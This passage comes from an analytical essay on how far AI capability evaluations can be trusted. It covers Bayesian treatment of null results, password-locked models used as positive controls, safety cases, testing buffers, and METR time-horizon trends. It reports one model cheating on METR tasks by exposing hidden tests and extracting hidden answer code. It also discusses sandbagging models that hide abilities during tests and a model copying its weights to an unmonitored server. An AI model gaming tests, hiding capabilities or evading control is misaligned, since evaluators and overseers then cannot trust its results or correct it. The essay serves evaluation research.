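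Money is not much of an obstacle either. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, reports an average cost of around $10 and a maximum below $60 for a run with a 50-million-token limit. Evaluators pay far more in total because they need many tasks and several attempts at each, but an attacker may care about only one target. AISI illustrates the danger with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which could move it past a capability threshold.

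These results are mostly about software. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suspects that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit. A person growing a pathogen gets slower and noisier feedback, so tests may miss less ability there, though HealthBench alone is not enough evidence for this. McFadyen and colleagues note that a flat score can mean either that more compute is useless for the task or that the evaluator's rules kept the model from using it, as Meta's did in 2024.

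Further training can reveal some of the abilities that a failed test misses. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that prompting did not reliably bring out abilities that researchers had trained models to hide, but training on a single correct example of the task brought out full performance every time.

Because test results depend so much on the set-up, *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, treats a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as only a claim about a testing configuration. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states more bluntly that tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. That is true, but a null result may still be informative, and the question is how much it should change a person's mind.

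### From a null result to a belief

Suppose somebody thinks there is a probability p that a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, the tests reveal it with probability d, the detection probability, and miss it with probability 1 − d. If it does not, suppose that the tests always come back empty, so that there are no false alarms. A null result can then arise in two ways, with probabilities p(1 − d) and 1 − p, and the probability that the model has the ability after all is

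p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have the ability, so p is 20%. Tests with a detection probability (d) of 90% find it in 180 of them and miss it in 20. The other 800 models also produce null results, so 20 of the 820 null results are misleading, and a model with a null result has a 2.4% chance of having the ability. If d is 50%, the tests miss the ability in 100 models and the chance is 11%. If d is 10%, the chance is 18%, only slightly below the 20% before testing.

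| Belief before the test | d = 10% | d = 50% | d = 90% | d = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 2.4% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

A null result is evidence that a model lacks an ability. It multiplies the odds that the ability is present by 1 − d, where d is the chance that the test would find the ability if the model had it. The odds stay the same only if the test could never have found the ability. Meta's original test had almost no chance of finding GPT-4 Turbo's ability to produce complete buffer-overflow exploits.

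People who disagree about d can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same null result. Suppose two people both think there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability. The first thinks the evaluators had a 90% chance of finding it if it was there, and the second thinks they had a 20% chance. After a null result, the first puts the probability at 2.4% and the second at 17%. The second now thinks the ability is about seven times as likely as the first does, although neither has made a mistake in reasoning. If a second, independent round also finds nothing, their estimates fall to about 0.25% and 14%, which makes the relative gap even larger.

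When people agree about d, a null result can instead lead them to agree about release. Suppose two people put the chance that a model has the ability at 50% and 5%, and both accept a detection probability of 90%. A null result lowers their estimates to 9.1% and 0.5%. Their odds still differ by a factor of 19, because the result multiplied both by the same number, but the gap between their estimates has shrunk from 45 percentage points to less than 9. If both would accept a model with at most a 10% chance of having the ability, they disagreed about release before the test and agree after it. With a limit of 1%, they would disagree after the test.

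Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, bases the required detection probability, d, on the harm from each of the two possible mistakes. A developer should release the model only if the probability that it is dangerous, times the harm from releasing a dangerous model, is no more than the probability that it is safe, times the harm from a needless delay. If a wrong release is 100 times as harmful as a needless delay, the odds of danger must be no higher than 1 to 100. Someone who starts at a 20% probability of danger, or odds of 1 to 4, needs a null result that divides the odds by 25, which requires d to be at least 96%. Someone who starts at 50% needs 99%. If a wrong release is 1,000 times as harmful, someone who starts at 20% needs 99.6%. A detection probability of 90% is not enough in any of these cases. One advantage of the rule is that critics who reject the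 ratio of harms have to state another to apply it.

Several tests together can have a high detection probability d if they miss the ability for different reasons. Two independent tests that each find the ability half the time have a combined d of 75%, and two null results should lower a 20% estimate that the model has the ability to 5.9%. If both tests miss the ability because the evaluators left out the same tool, the second adds nothing, and the estimate should stay at the 11% reached after the first. When a developer reports that a model failed a dozen tests, outsiders can infer little about d until they know whether all twelve used the same agent program and token budget.

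The assumption of no false alarms is reasonable when a test measures the dangerous capability directly, since a model that takes over a network has shown that it can. It is less safe for proxy tasks, such as a set of biology questions, which a model can pass without being able to guide a novice through laboratory work. Kaur extends the rule to allow for false alarms. If a test raises an alarm for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, a null result lowers a person's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 2.7%. If it instead raises an alarm for 85% of harmless models, the estimate falls only to 14%, because harmless models seldom get a clean result either. The percentages are illustrative, but they show why a high success rate for attacks in a red-team exercise, in which testers play the part of attackers, is not enough to establish that the test is good.

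### Abilities that appear only sometimes

A model may have an ability and still fail most of the time. A model that succeeds with probability s on each attempt fails 20 times in a row with probability (1 − s)²⁰, which falls to 5% when s is about 14%. So 20 failures in 20 attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 14%. Ten failures in ten attempts, the number AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, would be compatible with a rate of up to about 26%.

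A test will probably miss some success rates that are high enough to be useful to an attacker. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has an 82% chance of failing all 20 attempts in a test, but a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. At around $10 a run, AISI's average, 100 attempts would cost about $1,000. This calculation applies to some attacks much better than others. An attacker looking for a flaw in a copy of a piece of software can make many attempts unnoticed and see at once when one works. Someone breaking into a monitored network may set off an alarm with the first failure. A novice with 100 protocols for making a pathogen, only one of them correct, has no quick way to tell which one it is.

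Kaur has done the same calculations for tests of how often a model produces harmful output when prompted, where evaluators can make hundreds or thousands of attempts. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. This is useful when the harm is common, since a model with a true rate of 1% would have only a 0.5% chance of getting through all 520 prompts cleanly. At a true rate of 0.1%, it would have a 59% chance, so a clean result would show very little. To keep the chance of a clean result below 5%, evaluators need 299 prompts for a rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined had 2,100. Nobody has good measurements of the rates for catastrophic categories, such as help with biological weapons, so Kaur claims only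 that if they are low enough, no affordable set of fixed prompts can certify a model, and developers would need other evidence.

Kaur also argues, against critics who dismiss safety benchmarks, that a test with no failures can be stronger evidence than a test with one. Kaur compares a model that produces harmful output at a given rate with a model that does so at half that rate. With 520 prompts and a rate of 1%, a test with no failures is about 14 times as likely with the better model, and Kaur calculates that it carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a test with one failure. This is less striking than it sounds, because at that rate the worse model should produce about five harmful answers, so a single failure also favours the better model. A test with no failures is stronger evidence for the better model than one failure is for the worse model only when the worse model's rate is between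 about 0.13% and 0.27%. Below that range, where the rates of rare and catastrophic harms probably lie, one failure is the stronger evidence, and at a rate of 0.01% it is about 26 times as strong.

All these limits assume independent attempts, but real attempts often resemble each other. Test writers tend to produce many prompts from one template. If each template has 25 variants whose answers have a correlation of only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, then by Kaur's correction 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. Skilled human testing needs an even stricter count, because an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the answer to the last, has made one attempt. An independent second attempt has to start from scratch, ideally with a different expert.

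A limit of this kind also applies only to the set-up that was tested. Twenty failures with Meta's prompt would have put an upper limit on GPT-4 Turbo's success rate without a debugger or any way to test its answers, but not on its success rate with Naptime, where it scored 0.71 on the first attempt, including partial credit. Running more attempts with Meta's prompt would not have changed this, because more attempts reduce only the error that comes from chance.

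### A limit on a risk is not an estimate of it

Physicists faced a version of this problem around 2000, when some people worried that a new collider at Brookhaven in the United States might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn the whole Earth into exotic matter. Two groups of physicists answered with evidence from nature. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon, and astronomers don't see stars being destroyed in this way at any noticeable rate. One group concluded that the probability of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, and described this as a safe and stringent limit.

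Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected to how people used this number. The calculation gives only an upper bound on the risk, and only if its assumptions hold. Everything the physicists found was consistent with a risk of exactly zero, which is also what current theory implies. But the calculation doesn't rule out a risk as high as the bound, so Kent asks whether we would go ahead if we knew the risk was that high. Two in 100 million, multiplied by the six billion people then alive, is 120 expected deaths. He thought it clear that nobody would have authorised the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so the bound alone was not enough.

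The physicists had also wrongly concluded from their own figure that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year periods, and 50 million times 2 in 100 million is 1. The bound therefore allowed a high probability that the collider would destroy the Earth at some point in that time, though it did not show that this was at all likely.

People can misread a null result from an AI test in the same two ways. After 20 failed attempts, a developer may report that the model cannot do the task, which treats the true success rate as zero. A critic may reply that the model succeeds 14% of the time, which treats the upper bound as an estimate. Under Kent's rule, they would instead discuss whether they would release the model if they knew it succeeded 14% of the time. They might say yes if the task were drafting phishing emails, but presumably no if it were breaking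 into hospital networks, in which case they would need evidence beyond the 20 failures.

Turning a bound into an estimate requires a belief about the model from before the test. Suppose one person thought beforehand that every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. After 20 failures, their average estimate of the rate is 4.5%. Another person thought there was an 80% chance that the model could not do the task at all, and spread the remaining 20% evenly over the possible rates. Their estimate is now 0.05%. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 85, even though the data and the 14% bound are the same. Kent writes that we learn nothing about the actual value of the risk from a negative result, which is right about the result on its own. When people combine the result with their earlier beliefs, it changes their estimates but leaves much of their disagreement in place.

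Kent allows that a bound too weak to be convincing alone may still form part of a convincing case with other arguments, but he warns that the arguments may share assumptions. The physicists needed some theory to turn the Moon's survival into a number, so if the theory had been wrong, the number might have been wrong too. Similarly, a developer might say that its model failed the tests and that its staff, who know the model well, also doubt it could succeed. If the staff formed their opinion by watching the model work in the same agent program, their doubt adds little to the test results.

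### When a null result is strong evidence

Developers can still build a good case on failed tests. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out how. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. One type, the inability argument, holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if the developer published its weights and removed every restriction. It rests on the following claims:

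- A system that cannot do the proxy tasks cannot carry out the dangerous strategies that the testers have identified.
- The system fails the proxy tasks even after the developer has trained it to do them.
- Training of this kind reliably brings out the ability if the system has it.
- The system will remain unable for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or as people modify it.
- The testers are good enough, compared with real attackers and with the system itself, at finding dangerous strategies.

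Clymer and colleagues put most weight on training. In the kind of further training they call the gold standard, testers do the proxy task themselves and then train the system on records of their work. If the system still fails, that is strong evidence that it cannot do the task, at least in the way the testers did it. They consider failure after reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, less informative because the system is not directly rewarded for exploring cleverly. Training on the testers' work can still miss an ability, because the system may have a different route to the goal, the examples may be too few or too similar, or the training run may go badly. In 2024 they thought that researchers did not yet understand when this method works.

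Whether the system will remain unable depends on what happens after the test. Better software around models has repeatedly made them more useful without any change to their weights, and it will probably do so again. A developer that keeps the weights secure can watch for such improvements, test again and withdraw the model if necessary, but it can't withdraw a model whose weights it has published.

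Testers only have to match the likely attackers. Barnett and Thiergart concede that even a state that could outdo the evaluators has little reason to bother while the model is weaker than the state's own experts. That changes when the model can do something new, or can do familiar things so cheaply that an attack becomes possible on a much larger scale. The effort may then be worthwhile for a state even if the model is still worse than a good human.

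A wide margin of safety makes the whole argument strong. Testers can include easier versions of the dangerous task and find the difficulty at which a system starts to fail. If it can barely do the easiest version, the tests would have to be wrong by a very large amount for it to have the dangerous ability. In the formula, a wide margin raises d, because evaluators seldom miss by that much. Clymer and colleagues consider GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they ask for a large margin because later improvements in the surrounding software are hard to rule out, even for a model like that.

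The elicitation studies give a rough idea of how large a margin has to be. A 20-fold increase in budget lengthened the cyber tasks that frontier models could complete from about 2 hours of expert work to about 14. A developer who had measured 2 hours and thought the danger began at 6 would have believed in a threefold margin when there was none. The jump in buffer overflow scores, from 0.05 to 1.00, was larger still. A margin should be larger than the gain that a plausible change in tools or budget could produce, and evaluators can learn the size of that gain only by trying such changes on models they already have.

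Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as potentially strong but say they scale badly to more capable systems. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the abilities on the list of dangers, and an honest test would find them. The argument therefore works best for the least capable systems. OpenAI can no longer use it to rule out attacks on networks like AISI's Zero Energy by the two models that took over that network. For those attacks, it must argue from safeguards and monitoring, or from evidence about how the models behave.

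This partly reconciles people who seem to disagree about null results. Barnett and Thiergart say that failing to find an ability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the ability is absent. Clymer and colleagues combine a null result with further training, a wide margin and testers who can keep up with the attackers. The remaining dispute is over how often real evaluations meet these conditions, which is a question about the value of d.

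### Measuring the detection probability

Evaluators can measure d the way laboratories check a medical test, which is to run the test on samples known to be positive. The evaluators test models that certainly have the ability, without being told which ones those are, and d is how often they find it. Kaur calls these models positive controls and observes that AI laboratories routinely build them but almost never report the resulting detection rate. Kaur argues that nobody can weigh a null result without that rate.

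One way to get a positive control is to train a model to perform badly unless a password appears in the prompt. Anyone with the password can confirm that the model still has the ability, and the evaluators have to find it without the password. Taylor and colleagues did roughly this, and their results suggest that a null result after prompting alone deserves much less trust than one after further training. But they used only ten models, some of them harmless decoys, and say this is too few to estimate detection rates.

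If evaluators found the ability in all of ten planted models, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that d is at least 74%. Someone who initially gave a new model a 20% chance of having the ability could then still give it up to a 6% chance after a null result. To support a d of 90%, evaluators would need 29 planted models without a miss. They would need 74 to support 96%, the value required in the earlier example where a release is 100 times as bad as a delay. These numbers are large but not absurd. The planted models would also need to have different abilities and come from separate training runs, since 74 near-copies of one model would provide little more evidence than one.

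Other steps require fewer resources. AISI is trying to define minimum informative budgets by raising a model's budget until the hardest task it can solve stops getting harder. Evaluators who stop at that point can at least say that a larger budget of the same kind would probably not have changed the result. Developers could also publish the counts they already have. In nine public documents from frontier model developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and attempts.

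If the two people who put d at 90% and 20% agreed on a trial with planted models before testing the real one, they might end up with similar beliefs. After 29 successes in a row, nobody could still claim that the evaluators find only one planted ability in five. The doubter could still say that planted abilities are easier to find than natural ones. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) raises this problem. Prompting and further training easily brought out the hidden abilities of earlier password-locked models, and success on a model that is trivial to unlock doesn't show that the method is strong. The paper therefore asks for planted models that keep hiding the ability when skilled people try to elicit it, and for proof that the ability is still there, since otherwise evaluators could be searching for something that training had destroyed. A model that recognises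 tests and hides its abilities on purpose would be harder still, and a detection rate measured on more cooperative models would be too high for it.

Older models offer a partial answer to the doubter. When somebody finds a better way to use a model that has already been tested, evaluators can use the earlier results to measure d. Nobody planted GPT-4 Turbo's ability to exploit buffer overflows, and Meta's researchers missed most of it when they tested the model. Evaluators could retest older models with today's tools and budgets and publish how many of their old null results were wrong.

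## What tests of today's model say about the next one

Even a perfect test of today's model covers only that model. Its developer is usually already training a stronger one and would like to know in advance whether that model will need better protections, which can take months to build. Evaluators cannot test the stronger model yet, but they can look for precursors of a dangerous ability in the current one.

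### Precursors and buffers

A developer picks a dangerous ability, such as carrying out a whole attack on a defended network, and an easier precursor that a system should acquire on the way, such as completing the attack's early stages. It sets its threshold at the precursor and tests for it at intervals measured in months or added training. If a model fails the test, the developer continues until the next round, assuming that no model trained in the meantime can get from below the precursor to the dangerous ability. If a model passes, the developer must finish stronger protections before going further. Barnett and Thiergart draw the scheme as a row of overlapping bars. Each bar starts at a test and fades as training continues, and the next test must come before the last bar runs out.

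Developers and evaluators already extend their verdicts to future models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that this also held for future models within a stated scope. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) likewise presents its evaluation of GPT-5 as a step towards assessing "near-future models".

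The buffer must be wider when models improve faster. Suppose a developer measures ability as the length of the tasks a model can complete, in hours of skilled human work, believes that danger begins at 40 hours, and tests every six months. If task length doubles every seven months, it grows 2^(6/7) = 1.8-fold between tests, so a threshold of 22 hours is just low enough. If task length doubles every four months, it grows 2^(6/4) = 2.8-fold between tests, so the threshold must be 14 hours. If the threshold were still 22 hours, a model could score slightly below it, and its successors would pass 40 hours about three and a half months later and reach 62 by the next test.

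That calculation leaves out the time it takes to build protections. If that takes three months after the alarm, the buffer has to cover nine months of growth, which lowers the threshold to about 16 hours at the slower pace and 8 at the faster. The score may also be too low. In AISI's tests, giving frontier models 20 times as many tokens let them complete cyber tasks about seven times as long. A developer who tested with the smaller budget would need a buffer of 7 × 2.8, or about 20-fold, to cover six months of fast growth, and would have to sound the alarm at 2 hours.

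These calculations all cover the case where the gap is smaller than expected, a failure that Barnett and Thiergart blame on testing too rarely. A developer can reduce that risk by testing more often or setting a lower threshold. Neither step helps if the precursor and the dangerous ability arrive together. For example, a new training method that taught models to notice and correct their own mistakes might let a model that used to lose its way after five hours handle ten-hour and hundred-hour tasks equally well. Planners need to know how often abilities arrive together.

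### How far the estimate trails

Testing can also lag behind progress when the tests are simply too sparse. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this. They assume that evaluators can rank dangers along a single scale of severity, y, and that tests at each level have some sensitivity, r(y), the rate at which they detect ability there. The best current system has a true level y_t, and it fails every test above that level, so there are no false alarms. Evaluators take as their estimate, ŷ, the highest level that any test has detected. The probability that the estimate lies at or below a level x is then the probability that every test between x and the true level missed:

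P(ŷ ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y_t.

When the sensitivity is a constant k, the average gap between the estimate and the truth settles at 1/k. Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests on a scale from 0 to 10, with a danger threshold at 5 and systems that advance one unit per time step. Their figures imply sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. Evaluators notice that systems have crossed the threshold half a step late on average with the better tests and 1.5 steps late with the weaker ones. With the weaker tests, there is also a chance of just under 10% that they still have not noticed when systems reach the top of the scale.

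Suppose the evaluators run short of money for the hardest tests, so that sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. The chance of never noticing the crossing rises to about 10% with the better tests and 40% with the weaker ones, even though testing around the threshold has not changed. If the threshold is above level 6, the chance exceeds 80% in both cases. Such a lag in detection uses up part of the buffer. If one unit on the scale were one doubling of task length, an average gap of two units would mean that the best system could handle tasks four times as long as the tests had shown.

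Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the estimated frontier and tests of more severe abilities. They advise against putting all tests just ahead of the current estimate, where the next system will probably land, because that estimate is itself too low and each round of tests based on it repeats the error. If evaluators tested only at the danger threshold, they would see no upward trend on the way there, governments might take this as a reason to spend less on testing, and harms below the threshold would go unnoticed. Bova and colleagues also warn against delay, because evaluators who start late must build more tests in less time and know less about where to aim them.

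They also worry that if companies invest in tests early and then cut back as competition increases, the estimates will be accurate for a while and then quickly fall behind, just when people have come to trust them.

The numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues could not work out the sensitivity of real evaluations from published reports, and they say their stronger assumptions probably do not hold in practice. A single scale of danger cannot represent both hacking and biology. The formula also treats misses at different levels as independent, but tests that share an agent program tend to miss together. The advice on spreading tests still seems sound despite these objections, because it assumes only that evaluators are unsure where the frontier is.

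### METR's time horizons

The trend people most often use to predict the next model comes from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the models on the same tasks, and fits a curve of success rate against task length. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, calling METR's measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable systems.

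Extrapolating time horizons is appealing because they have grown by a roughly constant factor per month for years, across many models from several companies, though that factor has changed. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) compared the doubling times. A later post, *METR Time Horizons*, used METR's 2026 revision, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones.

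| Period | Source | Pace | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of 2025 | ryan_greenblatt | Doubling every 210 days | 1.8-fold |
| 2024 | ryan_greenblatt | Doubling every 185 days | 2.0-fold |
| 2025, to August | ryan_greenblatt | Doubling every 135 days | 2.6-fold |
| 2026 revision | *METR Time Horizons* | Tenfold every year | 3.2-fold |

A developer who sized its buffer by the long-run average would have found it too small within months.

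METR also has too few long tasks to extend the series reliably. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, it needs tasks that the model often fails. In May 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and said its task set could not reliably measure longer horizons.

A month later, METR (2026) found a worse problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent program. In one task the model put code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400,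 because it left no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Based partly on other scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend, it concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. That judgement was reasonable, but it relied on the trend to interpret a test that was supposed to check the trend. If GPT-5.6 Sol really had leapt ahead, this reasoning would have tended to hide it.

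*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-examined the series, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. An error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated speed of progress is therefore fairly robust, but a developer needs to know when a model will reach a particular threshold. If horizons double every four months, a 2.3-fold error moves that date by nearly five months.

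Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Across 228 tasks and 26 systems, tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so the jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This matters for setting buffers as well as for interpreting past progress, because a small improvement could carry a model across a tenfold buffer in a range where difficulty barely rises. Nobody yet knows whether there are similar ranges among tasks that take weeks.

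METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026, under a title saying that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress remained exponential on tasks that a computer can mark, but the models did worse than people on tasks that need judgement. For example, METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful.

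### Is the trend regular enough to plan by?

A planner needs only an upper limit on how fast progress will be before the next test. The record here is fairly encouraging. Greenblatt had thought there were decent arguments for a horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. They did so, and several also finished training runs much larger than GPT-4's, but progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, without a great jump. Assuming double the usual speed would have been safe. A developer could do the same today. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, task length would grow eightfold in six months, and the threshold in the earlier example would drop to 5 hours. This plan is workable, though it would bring in protections long before most models need them.

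Even if a general score rises smoothly, it doesn't show which abilities come with each improvement. In late 2026 OpenAI published its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score about the same, so nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute where Barnett and Thiergart work, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the graph. This is a more serious problem for a safety buffer than doubts about the pace of progress, because a buffer concerns particular abilities.

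The more serious worry is that AI systems now help build their successors, so the speed of progress may depend on the very abilities people are trying to forecast. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. A buffer based on past growth would then be too small to help. Barnett and Thiergart also warned that human evaluators might not understand the research well enough to know what to test for.

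METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence on this so far. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one (interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, with much uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though its view of possible obstacles had changed several times during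 the work.

METR listed reasons to doubt its own figure. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Further automation could also make the figure too low. Staff reported in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Outsiders cannot assess the figure much further because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found informative, saying it could speed up competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes people who already feared a takeover as far more alarmed since the report, and quotes a sceptic of rapid self-improvement who thought it "is missing too much", though some doubters have partly changed their minds.

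Other companies' figures are less dramatic. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, gives OpenAI's rate as 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the same kind of index, against 14 in an outside estimate that starts in late 2024. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 the company's agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By these estimates, the agents still failed more than half the time on tasks far shorter than METR's benchmark horizons. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolated benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

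Naam's point counts against forecasts that AI will soon do research unaided, because research often has vague goals and requires judgement. It counts for less where a machine can check success, as with a working exploit, and the benchmark trend is probably the better guide in those cases. Attackers can also tolerate many failures, unlike research teams. Even if the pace of progress doubled, the pessimistic buffer above would still cover it. The buffer fails only if each speed-up produces another faster than evaluators can test, and neither METR's report nor OpenAI's data can show whether that will happen.

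Setting a threshold for automated research requires deciding where on the path to full automation the danger begins. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk from automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially well before it was fully automated. A buffer measured back from full automation might therefore start too late.

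### Models at work before the tests are finished

Developers use new models for their own research and code, often for months before releasing them to the public, so the assumption here that testing comes before use may not hold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased. METR called them Model 2, whose training ended in July 2026, Model 3, whose training ended in August to September, and Model 4, whose training ended in September to October.

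Public measurements therefore trail the real frontier, as in the model by Bova and colleagues, but here more tests would not remove the cause. Kinniment and colleagues measured only public models. When METR published its Anthropic report on 5 November, Model 2 had existed for at least three months. If it followed a trend of one doubling every four months, it could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as a model that had just been the best when its training ended, not counting its two successors. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could still support the argument that the pace had hardly changed apart from one step at Mythos Preview, but adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

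This delay is mostly harmless for misuse as long as nobody steals the weights. Loss of control is the greater worry, because a misaligned model could get past the company's internal security while staff are using it. In Barnett and Thiergart's example, the model copies its weights to a server that nobody monitors. A model used for research has also helped to train its successor by the time it is released, so a flaw found only then may already have affected the next model.

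Developers could test saved versions of a model during training and test it again before giving staff access. This would take more rounds of testing, but the shorter intervals would also reduce the buffer developers need. If task length doubles every four months, it grows only 1.2-fold between monthly tests. Outside evaluators could do this only with the kind of access METR had at Anthropic, which companies can choose whether to grant. Monthly testing would still not protect against a sudden jump within a single training run.

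### Forecasts that somebody can score

Both sides could test their claims against the next model. According to thezvi, the data METR saw at Anthropic included forecasts of a future model's metrics. A company could publish such forecasts, or give them to an auditor, before training ends. For each forecast, it would specify the test, the agent program and the token budget, and give a range of results with a probability. After the model is finished, someone else would run the tests and score the forecasts.

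Of the few forecasts that can already be checked, some were too high and others too low. AISI expected that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy range, but two OpenAI models did. The fast scenario that Greenblatt considered for 2025 did not happen. He then expected, according to thezvi, that AI would speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which is too low if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending on computing power, but it is too early to tell whether that is right.

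A few forecasts of time horizons would not settle much. Doubling times of four and seven months give predictions that differ only 1.6-fold after six months. METR's narrowest interval for GPT-5.6 Sol spanned a factor of eight, and the two predictions would take 28 months to differ by that much. Companies would need to forecast many tests on every model, including those they do not release.

Forecasts of the order in which models gain abilities would be more directly relevant to buffers. Evaluators could list pairs of abilities, one easier and one harder, and predict that models will pass the easier test at least one round before the harder one. Most pairs could be harmless, drawn from ordinary programming or laboratory planning. If 29 independent pairs all came out as predicted, evaluators could say with 95% confidence that the easier test gives warning of the harder ability at least 90% of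 the time for abilities of that kind. Bova and colleagues add a useful rule that evaluators should register new tests together with the results they would expect if their current estimates were right and if those estimates were too low.

Barnett and Thiergart could fairly reply that a record built up during gradual progress is weak evidence about the first model that AI systems design largely by themselves. Forecasts for models trained with heavy AI help, such as Anthropic's internal ones, would therefore be the most informative. If results kept falling within the forecast ranges as AI did a larger share of the work, the case for planning by the trend would be much stronger. If results kept exceeding the ranges, or a harder ability appeared in the same round of testing as its precursor, developers would have to stop treating a model's failure on a precursor test as permission to train the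 next model.

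## Whether a passed test means real-world harm

When a model passes a test, we know it can do the task in the test, but it is harder to say what else follows. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests asking what an evaluation's designers measured and what claims that supports. One of her examples is a model that can spot errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. This is not direct evidence that the model can help a user work out why a real experiment failed, although the two abilities may overlap.

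### Four premises between a pass and a catastrophe

A pass on a proxy task leads to mass harm by misuse only if somebody wants to cause the harm and four further premises hold:

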